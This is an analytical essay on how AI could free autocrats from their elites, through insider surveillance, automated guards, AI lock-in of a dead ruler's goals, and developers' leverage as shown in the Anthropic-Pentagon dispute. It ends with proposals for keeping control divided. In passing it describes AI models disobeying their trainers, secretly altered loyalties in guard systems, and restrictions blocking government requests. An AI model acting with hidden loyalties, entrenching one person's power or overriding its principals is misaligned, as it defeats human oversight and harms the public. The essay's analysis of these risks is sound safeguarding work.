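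Rulers often choose loyal ministers over able ones, since an able minister can judge which plots are likely to succeed. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI offers autocrats a way to avoid this trade-off. They could use it to monitor subordinates more closely or to replace them with capable, obedient systems. A ruler with such systems might hear about a failing harvest sooner than Mao did, and might correct more of the errors that come from bad information. But the systems could not remove him if he ignored the news.

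So far, governments have mostly announced plans to replace staff with AI rather than carried them out. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The Russian state network RT already uses some AI presenters, and its head has said approvingly that they need no salary and will not get arrested. Replacing ordinary officials and employees like these would weaken resistance at lower levels, but would not by itself affect the few people who could depose the ruler.

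### Watching the elite

Insiders have to plot in secret, and AI could make that much harder. In the earlier example, a plotter who approached five colleagues had a 59% chance that none of them would report him. Suppose software also catches one approach in five, perhaps by comparing senior officials' movements and telephone records. The chance that the plot stays secret falls to (0.9 × 0.8)⁵, or about 19%.

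Now suppose that insiders always plot after a policy fails, but succeed only if the plot stays secret. Losing office would cost a bad leader 18, so he turns down rents smaller than

10 + 18 × (the chance that the plot stays secret).

The chance that the ruler behaves well is then 0.53 without the software and 0.17 with it. The true effect would probably be larger, because the software would deter many insiders from plotting at all.

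Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can reliably predict who will turn against a regime, because real threats are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, a system that is 99% accurate will flag about 99 real threats in a population of a million, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police cannot investigate them all without wasting time and angering the public.

This objection is much weaker for a small elite. The Chinese Communist Party elected a Central Committee of 376 full and alternate members in 2022. If four of them were plotting, the same system would flag about four plotters and four innocent people, and a suspicious ruler could dismiss all eight. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves think AI works better on known people in controlled settings than on unknown dissidents. Insiders are known people, and the state often provides their offices, drivers and telephones. But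 they would learn to avoid the software, and its developers would have few real plots to train it on.

Monitoring officials is also the best-documented use of AI. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

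Similar methods have since returned with stronger support from the leadership. In January 2026 the party's discipline commission promised a more digital system for supervising officials (Yang 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). Chinese guidelines also tell authorities to use AI to look for rigged bids for public contracts (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). In January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. In the city of Suihua, inspectors used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to find false claims for old-age benefits (Kam 2025, *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*).

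These cases involve money rather than plots, and the officials rank far below the Politburo. No public source shows whether China's leaders use AI to watch generals or one another. But a ruler can easily use a tool for finding corruption for political purposes. If most senior officials have broken some rule, a ruler who can search everyone's records can find a reason to dismiss any of them he distrusts. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials could resist abuses of power because politicians could not fully observe what officials thought or did. Leaders can now merge records once kept in separate systems and use them to punish officials they consider disloyal.

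### Revenue that needs few people

If AI comes to produce much of a country's income, a ruler could live on taxes from a few companies and data centres. Forethought and Kulveit et al. both compare this with oil, which lets governments spend without taxing their citizens. In the model, revenue from AI would work like the oil discovery described earlier, because insiders would have more to lose if another group took over. If τ rose from 10 to 40, they would dismiss a failing leader only if p were above 0.925, up from 0.7.

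*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to group Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as states that live on oil and leave most of their citizens in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani rulers have spent a great deal of oil money on jobs and services for citizens. Oil revenue has not freed rulers from their insiders. Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964, and the sultan of Oman lost his throne to his son in 1970. Both rulers had oil revenue but still needed people to protect them, so AI revenue would probably matter most in combination with automated force.

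New wealth may weaken established insiders sooner by creating rivals for their places. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that autocrats can use a new source of wealth to bring in allies and rely less on the old elite. He points out that one of Xi's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology in China. The state has also promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who succeed in this sector owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support.

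In selectorate theory, insiders who are easier to replace will accept less from the ruler and have more to lose by deserting him. AI could make insiders easier to replace without doing their jobs itself. Kaire thinks nobody yet knows how far this has gone in China. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI.

### Would insiders notice in time?

Insiders would presumably fight a ruler who announced a plan to make them all unnecessary. They are more likely to see a series of small steps, none of which seems worth a rebellion, as in Svolik's account of how rulers gain power. Steps towards automation are also easier to justify than purges. An army buys autonomous drones because its enemies have them, and a ministry installs anti-corruption software because its officials are stealing. Some insiders gain at first, such as a general whose units receive the drones.

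AI may also make it hard to tell who is responsible for an official's removal. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) find in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI can extend authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and obscure who is accountable for them. If an official loses his post after software flags him, his colleagues may not know whether the ruler was responsible.

The pressures to automate also reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of companies that profit from replacing workers, then use the money to influence the politicians and the public who might have stopped them. Military rivalry adds to the pressure. Forethought expects people to dismiss warnings of a coup as speculative while an army is racing to automate.

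How insiders respond depends heavily on how clearly they foresee the outcome. The minister in the earlier example, who stood to gain 10 or lose 50, needed an 83% chance of success to join a plot if he could safely stay out. If he now knows that he will lose his post, worth 30 to him, to automation unless the plot succeeds, he will join with any chance above 33%. If he sees only a 10% chance of losing the post, he still needs a chance of about 78%.

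Insiders who understood that AI was reducing the ruler's need for them could therefore be most dangerous to him shortly before they lost their power. He has good reason to move slowly, describe each step as modernisation and reassure the insiders he will need longest.

The officials who resisted Zero Trust show that insiders can sometimes stop such a step. But that system threatened their incomes immediately. A change that only makes a future coup harder gives insiders much less reason to object, especially if they are not planning one.

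A ruler might also escape dependence on the inner elite early, while his generals and ministers still run almost everything else. If a few battalions can hold a capital, he needs only an automated guard of about that strength to stop them from removing him.

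## What checks on a ruler could remain once AI does the work of the elite?

An automated guard could end a ruler's dependence on his generals, but people would still have to build it, repair it and improve its software. They might gain some of the power the generals lost. The ruler would also need machines that worked as intended, colleagues who let him install them, and a plan for what the machines should do after his death.

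### Could developers become the new selectorate?

A dispute in the United States shows how a government's dependence on an AI developer can lead to a struggle over control. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

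On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the exclusion.

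Hegseth relied on two laws, and the two courts that reviewed his decision disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges also noted several occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is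 Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic has the most power over Claude before delivering it. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it to do. The two bans were only terms in a contract. But Anthropic decides how to train each model, and its customers depend on it for a better version. A developer who quarrelled with a ruler could therefore refuse him the next version, but the current one would keep working. Unlike generals, who can withdraw their support on the day of a coup, developers could do so only if they had hidden something in the model beforehand.

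A developer's bargaining power also depends on how easily the ruler can replace it, as an insider's does in selectorate theory. With his remark about other suppliers, Hegseth reminded Anthropic that he could replace it. Yet the government found the company hard to give up. It allowed up to six months for the change, and the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under-secretaries wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. A developer would be even harder to replace if it were the only capable one available to the ruler.

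The case shows that a government may treat a developer's influence over its models as a threat, but not that developers could restrain an autocrat. Anthropic was able to refuse in public, sue the government and win in one court. Even so, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion, partly because of "an active military conflict". An autocrat could imprison the executives or seize the company. Anthropic was also defending limits on how the Pentagon used its product, not trying to decide who should govern. To become a selectorate, developers would need the power to depose a ruler and secure the state for his successor.

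A single engineer who could secretly change whom the guard obeyed might manage the first part without approaching anyone, whereas a general has to sound out his colleagues. This could make a ruler easier to overthrow than he is now, but his fall would depend on who had access to the software rather than on how he had governed. The ruler would have good reason to watch his engineers closely and divide the work among them. If AI systems eventually maintained themselves and designed their successors, he could replace the engineers too, so his dependence on them may be temporary.

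### What if the machines don't obey?

A ruler who replaces his human supporters with AI needs it to follow his orders in a crisis, which today's systems do not do reliably. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that models like Claude can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one appeals judge calling the model "unpredictable" and another calling it "a fundamental black box". The judges were discussing whether the Pentagon could distrust a supplier, but a ruler would have the same worry about his own AI guard.

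Machines that run the same software can also fail together. Suppose a ruler has ten guard units and survives a crisis if at least six of them obey. If each unit has a 10% chance of disobeying, independently of the others, he loses power in about one crisis in 600. If all ten run the same model, and there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every copy disobey, he loses power in one crisis in ten. The real difference between human and AI guards would be smaller, because a mutiny can spread among human soldiers. But a hidden fault may come without the warning that discontented soldiers often give.

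Testing would find some of these faults. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude with tasks that imitate real use before they approve it. A ruler could order similar tests, but a simulated coup would be hard to make convincing, and his engineers might be afraid to tell him that his guard had failed the test. Chinese officials hid food shortages after Lushan out of a similar fear.

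A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human troops as insurance, and their commanders would keep some power to remove him. How long he kept the troops would depend on how much he feared their commanders, so the rulers in most danger from insiders have the most reason to risk using unreliable AI. Suppose that each year a ruler's colleagues have a 10% chance of deposing him and an automated guard has a 5% chance of failing disastrously. Over ten years he has a 65% chance of falling if he relies on people and a 40% chance if he relies on the machines, so he will choose the machines. A ruler whose colleagues have only a 1% chance of deposing him each year would reject the same guard.

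Unreliable AI would not correct errors in government either. An AI guard that fails at random is as likely to fail a good ruler as a bad one, so the risk gives a ruler no reason to govern better. The risk also would not deter a ruler who did not know about it. Forethought thinks people are less likely to use AI for a coup if it is obviously pursuing aims they did not intend.

### Would insiders act first?

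Until the automated guard is ready, insiders still command soldiers. The minister in the previous section would join any plot with more than a 33% chance of success if he were certain to lose his post otherwise. But deposing the ruler would not be enough, because his successor would have the same reason to finish the guard. The men who removed Khrushchev decided that nobody should again hold both of his offices. Insiders who acted against an automated guard would likewise have to settle who controlled it, or they might soon have to plot against the new ruler with fewer troops.

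Insiders might get joint control of the guard without a plot by making it a condition of letting the project continue. Suppose office is worth 100 to the ruler if he shares control of the guard, 130 if he controls it alone, and nothing if insiders depose him. If he tries to take sole control, they revolt. When the revolt has a 40% chance of success, the attempt is worth 78 to him (0.6 × 130), so he will agree to share. When the chance is 20%, the attempt is worth 104, so he will take the risk. He prefers to share only if the chance is above about 23%, so insiders have to bargain before their chance falls below that level.

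The elite could not rely much on a ruler's promise to look after them later. The captains in Myerson's model could depose a leader who cheated them, but once an AI guard worked, the ruler could cancel a general's pension without fear of being deposed.

Insiders who act early might preserve the internal check on a ruler, but this would not itself correct a failing policy. They would be removing him for threatening their power, and he might be governing well. They could also mistake an ordinary weapons programme for such a threat and start a dangerous struggle needlessly.

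### What happens when the ruler dies?

Stalin and Mao escaped their colleagues' control, but after they died, their successors changed many of their policies. Forethought suggests that people who seized power with AI might stay in control indefinitely by leaving behind AI systems that pursue their goals.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution might keep its founder's aims with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that people can. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because members die and their replacements think differently. A digital system could keep exact copies of its instructions and itself, compare them regularly, and restore any copy that had changed. For situations the founder had not foreseen, it might consult a detailed simulation of his mind,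 if such a thing became possible. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution built on such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, if the systems really had those goals and no outside power could defeat them.

Few autocrats could meet the last condition, since most have powerful foreign rivals. But a dead ruler's instructions could do great harm in much less time. China's economy grew much faster after Mao died, and his successors broke up the rural communes within about a decade. If armed machines had been ordered to preserve the communes, his successors might have been unable to break them up. Death is now the only way of replacing a ruler that doesn't depend on anyone's courage, and such orders would prevent a ruler's death from changing policy.

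A ruler could also use AI just to settle the succession, without the danger of naming an heir in his lifetime. An AI system could keep his choice secret until he died and then obey the successor. The successor could change course, as new presidents in Mexico often did, but insiders would lose their say in choosing him.

Either plan would be most vulnerable just after the ruler's death. No ruler can anticipate every situation, and an instruction such as "defend the revolution" could support either side in a dispute among his followers. The engineers who maintained the systems would no longer have to fear him and might try to change the instructions. His colleagues would then have their best chance of taking control, but rival factions might fight over it. Most regimes have survived a ruler's natural death, but their armies were made up of people, who could recognise a new leader themselves,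 whereas an AI army would need someone to change its software.

AI could instead preserve a rule for replacing leaders. Suppose AI systems obeyed whomever a committee had elected, and stopped obeying him after ten years. A ruler would find this term limit much harder to evade than a written one. Later generations would also find the limit harder to change if it turned out to be bad.

### Joint control and personal control

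AI could strengthen the internal check if the ruling group controlled it together. Besley and Kudamatsu's model shows why, because it links the continuity probability, p, to control of force. Let s be the ruling group's share of effective support in a contest for power. Chance events also affect the result, so that

p = 2s − ½

when s is between a quarter and three-quarters. Below that range the group is certain to lose, and above it the group is certain to win. A group that controls the police and the army can raise s by keeping its opponents' supporters away.

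Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of politically active people, but each insider counts for as much as w outsiders, so s = w / (w + 1). If insiders have no advantage in force, w is 1 and p is 0.5. In the worked example, insiders dismiss a failing leader only if p is above 0.7, which requires w above 1.5. The table uses invented values for w and the cost of repression, b, and leaves out bribery.

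| Who controls the machines | w | p | b | Do insiders want to remove a failing leader? | Chance that a bad leader behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | No | 0 |
| The insiders jointly | 2 | 0.83 | 20 | Yes | 0.93 |
| The insiders jointly, with stronger machines | 3 | 1 | 20 | Yes | 0.85 |
| The ruler alone, but a successor from his group would inherit them | 2 | 0.83 | 2 | Yes, but he can stop them | 0.10 |
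| The ruler alone, and they stop working when he goes | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | No | 0 |

Joint control helps in this example because it protects the insiders from the other group without protecting the ruler from the insiders. They can dismiss him and keep the machines. If he alone commands the machines, they can no longer dismiss him easily, even if they would be safe afterwards. The number of machines matters less than whether he can use them against the insiders.

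The public could still be worse off under joint control. When w is 2, insiders will dismiss a failing leader only if control of the revenue, τ, is worth less than 18 to each of them, which gives them some reason to accept limits on how unequally the state divides revenue. When w is 3, they can't lose power, so they no longer have that reason. They could raise τ from 10 to 40, and a bad leader would still behave well 85% of the time. Each outsider would then receive 40 less in revenue than under a ruler from his own group, while good policy is worth only 10 to him.

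Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that successful "developmental states", a term scholars often use for the fast-growing autocracies of East Asia, combined independence from opposition groups with discipline by the ruling group. Jointly controlled AI might produce an extreme version of this combination. But outsiders could no longer threaten revolt, and that threat is sometimes why insiders discipline a ruler. And if insiders prefer private favours to good policy, greater security would only help them keep the favours.

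### Proposals to keep control divided

Forethought proposes ways to stop one person or a small group from using AI to take power. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup or to build secret loyalties into other systems. Independent teams should inspect the models, their training data and their training code. Developers should give several institutions access to their strongest systems, and governments should buy military AI from more than one company. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought designed these measures for democracies but thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

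AI systems that follow the law would restrain an autocrat only as much as the law does. They would have accepted the end of China's presidential term limit, because the legislature approved it. Requiring them to follow the law could still help a little, since a ruler who had to change the law first would give his colleagues some warning.

Insiders might gain more from machines that followed a particular body's decisions. In 1957 most of the Soviet Presidium turned against Khrushchev, but the army and the KGB helped him survive. If machine guards had to stop obeying a leader as soon as the Central Committee dismissed him, plotters would not need to win over the security forces first. But somebody would have to report the committee's vote to the machines, and a ruler who could expel its members would still control the result.

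Another possible check is to require several people's consent before anyone can use critical systems. The more people who must consent, the more the ruler would have to spend on bribes. In the earlier bribery example, each insider wanted about 2 to keep a failing leader. If the ruler needed the consent of four others to use the guard against his opponents, he could buy it for 8, and the chance that he behaved well would be 0.40. If he needed nine, the bribes would cost 18 and the chance would be 0.90. This works only if he can't choose the people whose consent he needs. A ruler who could purge them, as Xi has purged the Central Military Commission, would not have to bribe them.

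If an army buys its machines from several companies, no single developer can control them all. But if every system obeys the ruler, using several suppliers may make him safer, much as Saddam Hussein's rival forces protected him from one another. Shared access to the strongest AI would more clearly help insiders, because with their own advisers and inspectors they would not have to rely on the ruler's systems to learn what their colleagues were planning or whom the guard would obey.

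A developer could try to enforce limits through the technology itself. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that he could not remove technically enforced terms of service by himself. The Anthropic ruling makes such limits harder to enforce, even in a democracy. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent for a company to count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor could become such a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Companies that build in these limits may therefore lose government work to companies that don't.

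In an autocracy, divided control of AI would most benefit the people a ruler could soon do without, such as generals, security chiefs and possible successors. Most of them would probably prefer sole control, but joint control is better than being at a rival's mercy. No independent court would enforce an agreement among them, so they would need their own troops to enforce it and engineers they trusted to check the AI systems. Ordinary citizens would have little reason to help unless the agreement also gave them some protection from these insiders.

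The best time to establish checks may be during a succession, before anyone knows who will win. Forethought similarly argues that leaders in general have good reason to support safeguards while they can't be sure who would benefit from removing them. A new ruler also usually needs his colleagues more than an established one does. In China, the next succession may not come before 2032, when Xi's expected fourth term would end. On the timescale that Forethought considers plausible, AI could be able to do the elite's work before then.
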